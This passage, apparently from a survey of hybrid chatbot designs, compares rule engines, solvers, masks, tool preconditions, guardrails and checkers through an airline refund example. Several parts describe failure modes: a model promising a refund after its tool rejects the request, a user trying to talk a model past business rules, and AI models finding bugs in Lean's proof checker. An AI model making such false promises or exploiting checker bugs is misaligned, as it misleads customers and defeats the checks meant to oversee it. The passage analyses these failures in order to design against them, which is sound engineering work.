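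Amazon compiled developers' sample sentences into an exact matcher and trained a statistical model to recognise other wordings. Developers could supply only a few sentences, so Amazon offered ready-made intents and slot types that came with their own data. By default, it treated all of a skill's intents as equally likely, because the number of samples a developer writes for an intent is a poor guide to how often people will ask for it.

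The classifier picks the intent with the highest probability given the message:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i}\, P(i \mid \text{message})$$

For "can I get out of this?", the network might give `request_refund` 0.48, `change_booking` 0.41 and `book_flight` 0.11. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the passenger writes, so even a question about a lost suitcase gets a most likely intent from the list. Developers can add an intent for everything else, or have the system ask the passenger to rephrase when the highest probability is too low.

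Bocklisch and colleagues list other problems that grow with the number of intents. Developers lose track of the intents once there are several hundred, and adding one can change how the classifier classifies messages it used to get right. Users also describe situations instead of naming tasks, so "I lost my wallet" could be a request to block a card or to replace it. And most of these classifiers look at one message at a time, so a "yes" gets the same intent whatever the question was, and the script has to work out what the user agreed to.

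### CALM

Rasa's successor to this design, CALM, replaces the classifier with a language model. The model receives the whole conversation and descriptions of the tasks the assistant can do, and translates the latest message into one or more commands from a short list. The list has commands to start or cancel a task, fill a slot, ask for clarification, search a knowledge base, make small talk or hand over to a person.

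| Situation | Message | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a conversation | "I want to transfer $55 to John" | `StartFlow(transfer_money)`, `SetSlot(recipient, John)`, `SetSlot(amount, 55)` |
| The assistant has asked whether the user is travelling in economy class | "sadly" | `SetSlot(economy_class, true)` |
| In the middle of a transfer | "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | `SetSlot(amount, 45)`, `StartFlow(check_balance)` |
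| Start of a conversation | "card" | `Clarify(freeze_card, unfreeze_card, cancel_card)` |

The developer writes each task as a flow, a list of steps specifying what to ask the user, what to fetch from other systems and where to branch. A flow covers only the case in which the user answers each question. CALM supplies ready-made patterns for corrections, cancellations and interruptions, so the developer, unlike the designer of a telephone system in 2005, doesn't draw every path a conversation might take.

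CALM keeps the active flows in a stack, with the most recent on top. When the user asks for a balance in the middle of a transfer, CALM puts the balance flow on top, runs it, removes it and returns to the transfer. The language model can add flows to the stack and fill slots, but it can't edit or remove a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious user therefore can't talk the model into overriding the business rules. They are right about the rules, but a user can still lie about the facts, so a flow that can check whether the airline cancelled a flight shouldn't ask the passenger.

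Rasa's researchers built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM, using GPT-4, and once with intents, and tested both versions on 71 conversations. CALM passed 95.8% and the intent version 47.9%. In the largest category of tests, the intent version passed 22 of 24 and CALM passed all 24. On the other 47 tests, the intent version passed only 12, while CALM passed 44. The intent version also needed more code and data, with 1,713 lines compared with CALM's 1,169.

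The comparison is less one-sided than these numbers make it look. The same company built both versions, wrote the tests and used them to guide development. With more work, the intent version would have passed more tests. The tests varied what users did but not how they phrased it, so they don't measure how often the language model misreads a real customer. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on the figures.

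### The refund request in CALM

The airline's refund rule fits into one short flow, shown here in a simplified version of CALM's notation:

```
refund_ticket:
  description: cancel a ticket and get the money back
  steps:
    - collect: ticket
    - action: look_up_booking
    - if: hours_since_booking <= 24 or fare_flexible or airline_cancelled
      then: refund_in_full      # after the passenger confirms
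      else: explain_no_refund
```

The passenger with a mother in hospital bought an inflexible ticket at 9 p.m. on Monday and writes at 11 p.m. on Tuesday.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Command from the language model | `StartFlow(refund_ticket)` |
| Fact from the passenger | the booking reference, which the flow asks for |
| Facts from the airline's records | booked 26 hours ago; fare not flexible; flight not cancelled |
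| Rule | none of the three conditions holds, so no refund |
| Reply | "You booked this ticket 26 hours ago. We refund this fare only within 24 hours of booking, or if we cancel the flight." |

"I booked last night" has no effect on the result, because the flow has no slot for it.

The reply is correct but rather cold. CALM has an optional component in which a language model rewords the prepared reply to suit the conversation. The model would probably add something kind about the mother, but it could also promise an exception, because the network rather than the rule would then determine what the passenger reads. The flow still wouldn't pay the refund, so the airline would be in Air Canada's position. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge that rewording may change the meaning and leave the developer to decide whether to use it. The airline could keep the sentence about money fixed and let the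 model write only the opening.

### Rules that set conditions instead of steps

Laws and policies mostly state conditions rather than the ordered steps of a flow. To apply them, some builders use a language model to extract the facts of a case in a formal notation, and a program called a solver to derive what follows from those facts and the rules.

In *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot of this kind from an 11-page Danish guideline for close contacts of people infected with Covid-19. During the pandemic, many people were unsure how to interpret the guideline and sometimes queued for hours on a telephone helpline.

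The rules form a graph of activities joined by arrows. One type of arrow means that an activity can't happen until another has. Other types mean that one activity makes another obligatory or removes it. Anything the graph doesn't forbid is allowed. In a second example, on grants for students with disabilities, a case worker who asks an applicant for medical information must then set a deadline. The applicant may send the information or ask for an extension until the deadline passes, which removes both options.

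In the Covid-19 chatbot, a rule engine chooses the next question from those still open. The citizen clicks an answer or types freely. The language model receives the typed text along with the open questions and their permitted answers, and returns one of those answers. For example, it turned "No way, it is my neighbor" into "No" for the question "Do you live with the infected?" If a message also seems to answer a later question, the chatbot asks the citizen to confirm that answer before using it. The chatbot displays its interpretation under each reply, with a pencil icon for correcting it.

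According to Chalkidis and colleagues, this guarantees that the engine can't skip an obligation or reach a conclusion that the rules don't allow. The engine can check that a date is a date, but it can't reject a value of the right type that the model has inferred wrongly. If the model wrongly decided that the neighbour lived with the citizen, the engine would apply the rules for a shared household. The model also gives no confidence score, so the chatbot can't flag doubtful interpretations for checking.

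The Danish researchers have a working prototype but have not yet measured how often it misinterprets what people say. Privacy law prevents them from testing it on real conversations, so they plan to use invented cases that case workers have reviewed.

### How misreadings carry through

In all these designs, the system applies the rules correctly to the facts the network extracts, but those facts may be wrong. If the network extracts all the relevant facts correctly in 97% of cases, an airline with 100,000 refund requests a year will base about 3,000 decisions on wrong or missing facts, even if its rules are perfect.

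Some of those 3,000 will be right by luck. If a passenger has a flexible fare, for instance, the refund is due even if the system has the booking time wrong. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which all the facts are right and $m$ the share of misread cases in which the rule gives the same answer anyway. Then

$$P(\text{correct decision}) = q + (1-q)\,m$$

With $q = 0.97$ and $m = 0.5$, the system decides 98.5% of cases correctly. Better rules can't raise this figure, because the rules are already perfect.

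The risk of error also grows with the number of facts the network has to extract. If it extracts each fact correctly 97% of the time and a decision needs four, all four are right in only about 89% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. The refund flow avoids most of this risk by taking three of its four facts from the airline's records. The network interprets only the request, and if it mistook a date change for a cancellation, the passenger would notice when the bot asked them to confirm the cancellation.

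A misreading is also easier to find than an error inside a language model, because the system stores each fact separately. The reply above mentions the 26 hours, so a passenger who booked that morning could object immediately.

### Tax cases with perfect rules

Researchers have measured misreadings most cleanly in tax law, using a collection called SARA. It contains 376 invented cases about nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. Its creators translated the sections and every case by hand into Prolog, a programming language of facts and rules that uses backward chaining, as MYCIN did. The hand-written versions solve every case, so if a language model translates a case and the program then gives a wrong answer, the error must be in the translation.

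*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with giving the same models the statutes and asking them for the answer directly. Some questions asked whether a statement about a case was true, and others asked for the exact tax owed.

| Model | True or false, direct | True or false, via Prolog | Tax owed, direct | Tax owed, via Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
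| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 83.5% | 41.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% | 87.5% |

Prolog helped GPT-4o enormously on the tax sums but made very little difference to GPT-5.1, which could already do most of them. On the true-or-false questions, all four models did better without it. The gap was widest on questions with no arithmetic, such as whether someone counts as a dependant. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% directly and 80% through Prolog. A likely reason is that translating each story into a fixed vocabulary of 61 kinds of event loses details. Even the best translator in the table got one tax sum in eight wrong with perfect rules, so 97% was a generous assumption for cases this complicated. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better both with and without Prolog.

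The solver's advantage was clearer when Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the figures in the statutes and the cases. On true-or-false questions that needed arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's direct score fell from 99% to 75%, while its score through Prolog stayed at 98%. GPT-5's direct score fell from 98% to 73%, while its score through Prolog stayed at 95%. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro could usually pick out the original text of a case from reworded copies, which suggests that the cases were in its training data. A model that has partly memorised the old answers is a poor choice for an organisation whose rules change every year. In one exception to the pattern, o4-mini's score through Prolog on the tax sums fell from 85% to 70%.

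A solver also makes errors easier to detect. In Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, the system declined to answer if the generated program failed to run within ten seconds. With the hand-written statutes and five similar solved cases to imitate, GPT-4.1 got 87 of 100 tax calculations right and 8 wrong, and declined 5. When the system answered only if two separate translations agreed, it got 81 right and 5 wrong, and declined 14.

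Requiring two translations to agree cut the estimated cost per case from $248 to $40 on average. The difference was so large because a few of the single translation's errors were very large, and with only 100 cases the $248 figure is extremely uncertain. The estimate included overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on large underpayments, and $270 for each declined case, which is the average cost to an American of filing a return. Requiring the translation to agree with the model's own direct answer removed all the wrong answers, but the system then declined 53 cases.

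### Asking for missing facts

The tax cases come with all the facts, but a customer rarely supplies everything at once. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) tested a system that has to ask for missing facts. The test used 8,276 questions about rules on the British government's website, such as whether someone could claim married couple's allowance. The system received three passages, at most one of them relevant, and no information about the person's circumstances. It could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions and had to answer "yes", "no", "irrelevant" or "more", where "more" meant that it still lacked a necessary fact.

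In their system, a language model also writes the rules, turning each passage into a small Prolog program. Under the program for the allowance, a person is eligible if they don't claim marriage allowance and they or their partner were born before 6 April 1935. When the solver needs a fact it doesn't have, the system prompts the user for it, much as MYCIN did. If the user doesn't know, the system tries the rule with the fact set to true and then to false. If both give the same result, it returns that answer; if not, it outputs "more". This check would let the airline's passengers with flexible fares get an answer even if they couldn't remember when they booked.

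| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the passages and asks its own questions | 42.8% |
| The same, with a larger model | 53.7% |
| NeSy-RAG, with the smaller model | 61.1% |
| Smaller model, given the right passage and all the user's facts | 64.1% |
| Larger model, given the same | 69.9% |
| System trained on this kind of question | 77.9% |

NeSy-RAG's advantage over the first two systems came largely from detecting missing facts. It correctly answered "more" in 61% of the cases that called for it, compared with 19% for the smaller model on its own, which usually gave a definite answer instead. But NeSy-RAG also answered "more" in 31% of the cases where the correct answer was "yes", probably because the generated rules contained unnecessary conditions. Its overall score of 61% is far too low for a public service. The models were small, and nobody had checked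 the rules they wrote, so some of the rules the solver used to decide were wrong.

### Letting only the visitor's words count

Wrong facts can also come from the system's own statements. For example, a property company's chatbot might mention a flat at €325,000, and the language model might then record that price as the visitor's budget. *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration* (González and Díaz, 2026) describes GRACE, a system designed for business websites, which has a rule against this.

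A manager first describes what the company wants to learn about each visitor, such as budget, location, requirements and contact details. A language model turns the description into a list of goals, which the manager approves. During the conversation, GRACE keeps a flag $s_i$ for each goal, 0 for open and 1 for complete. Only something the visitor wrote may complete a goal. The chatbot may use the price to ask whether €325,000 is around the right budget, but the goal stays open until the visitor replies. If $z_{t,i}$ is 1 when turn $t$ contains acceptable evidence for goal $i$, the update is

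$$s_{t+1,i} = \max(s_{t,i},\, z_{t,i})$$

so a completed goal never reopens.

In 34 scripted conversations with 119 visitor messages, no goal reopened, which the formula guarantees. All the flags were right after 84.9% of the messages and at the end of 94.1% of the conversations. The errors came from the language model that judges the evidence. When a visitor wrote "I need three bedrooms and a swimming pool", GRACE marked the budget as complete and left the requirements open. The system doesn't count the company's words as the visitor's, but a model still has to decide what the visitor's words are evidence of. González and Díaz work for the company that makes GRACE, and they haven't yet compared it with other designs.

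In the airline example, this rule would make sense for the request to cancel, which should come from the passenger and not from the bot's offer. It would be a bad rule for the booking time, since the reservation record is more accurate than "last night". GRACE's flags also can't represent a change of mind. If a passenger asks to cancel and then writes "actually, forget it", the flag would need to return to 0.

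### Interruptions and requests no flow covers

Critics of scripted systems say that real conversations don't follow a script. CALM is designed to handle interruptions with a stack and repair patterns, and this solution is fairly convincing. In one of its designers' tests, a user confirms a transfer and asks in the same message whether there are any fees. The assistant answers the question and completes the transfer. The Danish chatbot's graphs are even more flexible, because they prescribe an order only where the rules require one.

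However, adding a language model to a script doesn't always make it feel less rigid. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed system tried with nine middle-school students at a robotics summer camp. A script asked them about their goals and plans, and a language model judged whether each open answer was detailed enough for the script to move on. If a student who wanted a robot to walk and talk said only that they would do it "by coding", the model asked for more. The students gave richer answers about their goals and activities, but some of the follow-up questions were repetitive or missed the point, and the students became less engaged. Nine students are too few to generalise from, but airline passengers would presumably react similarly to a bot that kept repeating a question.

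When no flow covers a request, CALM can search a knowledge base or pass the conversation to a person. Otherwise it replies with something like "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." Suppose a passenger wants to transfer a ticket to her sister and the airline has no flow for name changes. A language model on its own might invent a procedure, so a refusal or a hand-over is better for the airline, though it doesn't help the passenger much. Developers can count the refused requests and write flows for the common ones, but CALM can't fill these gaps itself.

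### Who writes the rules

*ADL* (2025), which presents a rival way to build chatbots, points out that CALM requires developers to define every flow, reply and conversation state explicitly. Bocklisch and colleagues argued in their 2024 paper that CALM still takes less work than the intent-based design, because developers no longer have to collect sample sentences or script every interruption. The line counts support this claim, but the saving is in the language processing, and settling the airline's 144 combinations takes as long as it did before.

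Large sets of rules also remain hard to manage. Chalkidis and colleagues say their graphs become difficult to understand beyond 20 to 30 activities, and are looking for ways to split the graphs into reusable parts. They also want language models to draft graphs from legal texts and people to check the drafts.

In the tax experiments without hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 had to translate the statutes as well as the case, and with no solved examples to imitate it got 39 of the 100 sums right instead of 87. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, got 75 right. Jurayj and colleagues accept that translating a whole tax code by hand is a lot of work, but note that researchers have already encoded the French one and that American companies build similar logic into their tax software. An organisation that already has its rules in a program, as most airlines do for fares, can attach a language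 model to it without writing the rules again.

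## Hybrids in which a neural network decides and rules limit or check it

An airline with a working refund program can also let a neural network run the conversation and decide what to say and do at each turn, while the program only forbids certain actions or rejects bad replies. This design copes better with requests that no flow covers, because the network can always produce some answer, but the rules work only where a developer has attached them.

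### Removing forbidden actions

Researchers first developed the basic technique for telephone systems. In the 2000s, some began to let a learned policy choose the system's next action, using a mathematical model called a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The policy kept a probability for each thing the caller might want and picked the action with the best expected result, which helped with speech recognition errors such as "Austin" for "Boston". But the policy could choose any action at any time, so a company couldn't be sure that the system would ask where a caller was leaving from before it printed a ticket.

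Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, ran a learned policy alongside a hand-written controller. At each turn, the controller listed one or more permitted actions, and the policy chose among them. Williams tried this on a voice dialler at AT&T, which connected callers to any of 50,000 employees by name. On the first turn, the only permitted action was to ask for the name. The system could put a call through only after it had tried to confirm which person the caller wanted.

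In simulated calls, the learned policy eventually did better than the hand-written controller, with or without the nominations. The nominations didn't raise its final success rate, but with them it needed far fewer practice calls, and its results varied less when Williams repeated the training. The restrictions also guaranteed that the system would never transfer a call without trying to confirm the name, which a high average success rate can't guarantee.

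Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, built a similar restriction into a neural network. Their network gives a probability to every action on a fixed list. Some actions are sentences with blanks for details such as a city, and others are instructions to other software, such as placing a call. The developer's code supplies a mask, which has a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one. If $p(a)$ is the network's probability for action $a$ and $m_a$ is its mask value, the new probability is

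$$p'(a) = \frac{m_a\,p(a)}{\sum_b m_b\,p(b)}$$

Suppose such a network handles the passenger with a mother in hospital, who writes 26 hours after buying an inflexible ticket:

| Action | Network's probability | Mask | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the refund | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain that no refund is due | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Offer to change the date | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
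| Pass the case to a person | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by 0.45 makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The network ranked paying the refund first, but the system now explains that no refund is due. The mask doesn't change the order of the remaining actions, so if the network had ranked the date change above the explanation, the passenger would have received an irrelevant offer.

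The list also includes every sentence the system can produce, so the developer can mask "We have refunded your ticket" along with the refund itself.

### The experiments of 2017

Williams and colleagues tested their network on restaurant bookings. On computer-generated conversations, the network and hand-written rules both got every turn right, while the best earlier learned system got 96%. Conversations between real people and a spoken system were much harder. The rules got 33.3% of those turns right, the best earlier learned system 51.1%, and the new network 55.6%. Adding the mask lowered the network's score to 52.7%, and no version got more than 2% of whole conversations right. The test was harsh because a reply counted only if it matched the recorded one exactly, and the recorded systems followed different strategies in the training and test data.

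The reduction in training data was clearer. The network matched the earlier learned systems after training on 200 conversations instead of 1,618, but it required about 250 lines of hand-written code.

Williams and colleagues also compared the network with a rule-based system that Microsoft's support staff had written for its customers. The rules handled 64.9% of test conversations about forgotten passwords without a mistake, and 42.1% of those about blocked accounts. After about 30 training conversations, the network was more often the one that got further before making a mistake. The researchers used no mask here, because any question could sensibly follow any other. The result is therefore good evidence for learning when to use prewritten replies, but not for using masks. The old rules were still useful, because the researchers could generate sample training conversations from them.

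The network in the restaurant tests chose from at most 58 actions. A language model can write any sentence, so nobody can list its possible replies and mask the bad ones. Masking individual tokens helps to force output into a fixed format, but blocking the word "refund" would also block "we can't refund this ticket". Developers therefore mostly control what the model reads and which software it can use, or check what it writes.

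### Documents and tools

Retrieval controls what the model reads before it replies. A search program looks for relevant passages in the organisation's documents and adds them to the model's input. The search usually compares embeddings, so "can I get out of this?" can match a page about refunds even though they share no important words. But for a passenger who bought a ticket in April, the search could also return the airline's old voucher rule, which still applies to tickets bought before 1 March.

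Having the right passage makes a correct reply more likely but does not guarantee it. GPT-4o, for example, broke policy in τ-bench. With retrieval, however, another program can compare the reply with the retrieved text.

Tools allow stricter control. A tool is a function that the model can request by writing its name and the necessary details in a set format, and an ordinary program then runs it. The developer can put the business rule inside the function as a precondition, which must hold before anything happens:

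```
refund_ticket(booking_reference):
    booking = look_up(booking_reference)
    if booking.hours_since_purchase <= 24
       or booking.fare_flexible
       or booking.airline_cancelled:
        pay_refund(booking)
        return "Refund paid."
    return "Refused: no condition for a refund holds."
```

The function takes only the booking reference from the conversation and looks up everything else, so neither the passenger's arguments nor any bias in the model toward the passenger can change the result.

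At 11 p.m. on Tuesday, the passenger asks to cancel the booking. The model requests `refund_ticket`, but the function finds that the ticket is 26 hours old and rejects the request. The model's reply will probably explain the refusal kindly, but it could also say, "The system won't process this automatically, but because of your mum's illness I've arranged for the full amount to be back on your card within a week." The model could even promise the refund without requesting the function.

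In both cases the airline's accounts are correct, but the passenger has a false promise in writing, as in the Air Canada case. The airline can have the function return a finished sentence about the refund and show it to the passenger unchanged, but the model still writes the other replies and may contradict that sentence.

A precondition also applies to only one action at a time, so it may not catch a mistake in the order of steps. One τ-bench agent, for example, used its only exchange on the first of two items. To prevent this, the function would have to require a complete list of items, and the model would still have to ask for that list.

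Some companies keep such rules outside the individual functions, where they are easier to review. Amazon has a language called Cedar for rules about who may do what. It uses Cedar to secure the work of AI agents, according to the title of a company post cited in *AutoCedar* (2026). According to the website of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, Amazon's engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar and compared the model with the working code. This is good evidence that Cedar applies a policy as written, though the airline could still write the wrong policy.

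*Decision Models in Agentic Architectures* (Porcelli, 2026) recommends writing the rules in DMN, a standard notation for business decisions, so that business leaders can own them while engineers look after the rest of the system. The decision is then deterministic, but the neural network may still fail to invoke the rules or may misreport their result.

### Programmable guardrails

Guardrails are programs that control what passes between the user and the model. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a free toolkit from the chip company Nvidia. The toolkit first has the model summarise the user's message in a short standard phrase, such as "ask about refund", guided by the most similar of the developer's examples. If the phrase matches one of the developer's flows, that flow determines the next step. Otherwise, the model generates the next step itself. The model then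 writes a reply for that step.

Control can therefore shift within a conversation, with rules deciding on the topics the developer foresaw and the network deciding on all the others. Rebedea and colleagues present this as an advantage because a model given a flow for booking bus tickets should be able to produce a similar one for flights. That may be fine for a booking, but it would be risky for a request such as the ticket transfer between sisters, which CALM would decline or hand over. The review *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the toolkit depends heavily on its search for similar examples. If that search misses the refund examples for "get out of this", the refund flow may never start.

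Other guardrails in the toolkit check text. With both the input and output checks on, GPT-3.5 blocked close to 99% of harmful requests, compared with 93% without them, and wrongly blocked 2% of harmless ones. A fact-checking guardrail uses a language model to judge whether a reply follows from the retrieved passage. It was right 80% of the time on a test in which half the answers were false but looked like the true ones.

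These results are from 2023, and current models would presumably do better. Using the flows took three model calls in a row for each reply, which made it about three times as slow and expensive as a single call. A developer decides when a check runs and what happens if a reply fails it, but in this toolkit the judgement about the text still comes from a neural network.

### Drafts and critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that something other than a language model should judge whether an answer is correct. In the LLM-Modulo design, a language model proposes a plan and programs called critics examine it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether a trip stays within its budget. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. A controller gathers the objections into a new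 prompt, and the model tries again. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

If the hard critics are accurate, every plan the system releases is correct, however poor the model is, but the model determines whether the system ever finds a correct plan. On block-stacking problems, GPT-4 alone solved about a third. With an exact checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, it solved only about 10% with the checker, because it rarely proposed a correct plan, although the checker could still recognise one.

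Kambhampati and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 checked its own solutions to a colouring puzzle. It did worse than without checking, because it often failed to recognise a correct solution and replaced it with a wrong one.

The claim in their title, that models cannot plan, is out of date. Models that master unfamiliar games and solve open mathematical problems can plan in the ordinary sense of the word. But better models still make mistakes, and a model that checks its own work may make the same mistake twice. For example, a model that takes "last night" to mean "within 24 hours" when writing a reply is likely to accept that reply when checking it.

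### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose 5% of the model's drafts are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong ones but also rejects 3% of the good ones. For 10,000 drafts:

| | Delivered | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Good drafts | 9,215 | 285 | 9,500 |
| All drafts | 9,265 | 735 | 10,000 |

So 0.5% of all drafts reach passengers with a mistake, a tenth of the original share, and the system refuses 2.85% needlessly. In general, if $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $r$ the share of good drafts that it rejects, then

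$$\text{delivered wrong} = e(1-c), \qquad \text{refused needlessly} = (1-e)\,r$$

A much less accurate checker is hardly usable. If its 20% error rate applied equally to good and wrong drafts, the fact-checking guardrail would let through 100 of the 500 wrong drafts and reject 1,900 good ones.

A checker also saves less money as the model improves. This example uses the earlier costs of $36 for a false promise and $4 for a case that staff have to handle, and assumes that every wrong draft contains a false promise. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the checker saves the airline about $13,300 per 10,000 drafts, before running costs. If 0.5% are wrong, it saves about $250, and 87% of the drafts it rejects are good. It loses money if fewer than about 0.4% are wrong.

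The airline could let the model try again before it hands a case to staff. If the second drafts had the same error rates, only about 54 of the 735 rejected cases would still need a person, but there would be about four more wrong replies. In practice, the difficult cases would probably fail again more often than that. Each further attempt also raises the chance that the model will word a false promise in a way the checker misses.

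### Checking replies against logic

Amazon sells a checker that uses formal logic. Its cloud computing business, AWS, announced in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) that customers could use it to compare a model's replies with their policies. As *VERAFI* (2025) describes the method, a language model first translates the written policy into formal rules, much as Bayless and colleagues did in their research at Amazon. The airline's policy would become something like

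$$\text{refund promised} \;\rightarrow\; (\text{hours since booking} \le 24) \,\lor\, \text{fare flexible} \,\lor\, \text{airline cancelled}$$

where the arrow means "only if" and $\lor$ means "or". To check a draft, the system also has to translate the draft into these terms. If the draft promises a refund and the record shows 26 hours, an inflexible fare and no cancellation, the solver finds a contradiction. If the translation instead takes the booking time from the passenger's "last night" and sets it at 12 hours, the solver finds nothing wrong.

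The solver designs in the previous section have the same weakness, but there the solver determines the answer, while here it can only check an answer the model has already written.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Read literally, this is the best-case rate at which the checker recognises the 9,500 correct drafts. The airline would care more about how the checker handles the 500 wrong ones. The soundness that Bayless and colleagues measured is closer to what the airline needs, but it would have to measure soundness again on its own policy.

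According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks return findings but don't block replies, and the customer's own software decides whether to send the reply, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools that AWS added in June 2026 for customers who often get ambiguous translations. Better descriptions of the variables can settle whether "hours since booking" starts at payment or at confirmation, but they help less where the policy itself is vague. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) acknowledges that the method needs precise rules and doesn't suit decisions that require human judgement.

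### Cyc as a checker

Many bad replies break no written rule. For example, telling a passenger to wait at the gate for a flight that left yesterday contradicts common sense but probably not the refund policy. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposed pairing language models with Cyc, a large collection of hand-written common-sense knowledge, partly to catch such errors. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

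They suggested that Cyc could look for reasons to reject a model's false statements, draw new conclusions from what a user and a model had written, and give step-by-step explanations that people could check. It could also generate millions or billions of obvious truths as training data. Language models, in turn, could help expand Cyc by translating English into its logic. GPT-3's translation of a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date looked promising at first, but it wrongly represented the date, rather than a person, as touching the object.

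Cyc had already done a related job, checking statistical findings instead of a language model's output. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them probably meaningless. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation, for example from a mutation through a protein to weakened bones. A chain often implied something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that the researchers could look for in the patients' records.

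Lenat and Marcus proposed several ways to combine a language model with Cyc but reported no test of them. Checks against Cyc would also be less conclusive than checks against a refund rule, because nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. In one example, Cyc is asked what language Fred speaks at home. He is a Spaniard, so he probably speaks Spanish, but he lives in Vitoria, where in the example most residents speak Basque. Cyc gives more weight to the second argument because it is more specific, which is sensible but doesn't prove that Fred speaks Basque.

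There was also a practical obstacle. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which takes up the proposal, describes Cyc's reception outside its own company as lukewarm and suggests that its secrecy may be one reason. Language models have since become much better at reasoning, so Cyc would probably have fewer mistakes like the Romeo one to catch.

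### Why checking works so well in mathematics

In mathematics, pairing a neural network that proposes with a program that checks has been very successful. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

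They could do this so quickly because the proof is a formal one. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed four things:

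- The statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people reported the same result.
- The code proved that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof was valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these programs checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

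Checkers have to be nearly perfect because the model may fail often. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect checker will reject the 999 failures and accept the one correct proof. But if the checker accepts even one in 1,000 bad proofs, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong. This is why bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on each proof, caused alarm in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, which included a new checker that has been proved unable to accept a false proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

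An airline can't accept 999 failures for every success, because a passenger has one conversation and wants a reply within seconds. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can wait for it. The model also writes a Lean proof in the checker's own language, so the proof needs no translation, and checking it requires no facts about the world, such as when somebody bought a ticket.

The specification still has to be right, even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code for 290 papers. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

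A mistake like the one in Fermat's theorem is usually found because nobody can prove a false statement, but no failed proof will reveal a mistake in a refund rule. If the airline forgets to write into the rule that its own changes to a booking restart the 24 hours, the checker will keep rejecting correct refund offers.

Most of what makes a reply good has no formal definition. The airline can require every amount in a reply to match the reservation record, and a program can check that exactly, but the airline can't define a promise in the same way. "Don't worry, we'll sort this out for you" could be plain sympathy or a commitment to refund the money, and two of the airline's staff might disagree about which.

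## What direct comparisons have shown

Researchers have compared hybrids with scripts and language models used alone, both in open-ended chat and on narrow tasks such as looking up a fact. In chat, scripts and hybrids led until about 2020, but language models have since overtaken them. On narrow tasks, hybrids have often won, but many of the tests used models that are now out of date, and some were set up in ways that favoured the hybrid.

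### ALICE, Mitsuku and the Loebner Prize

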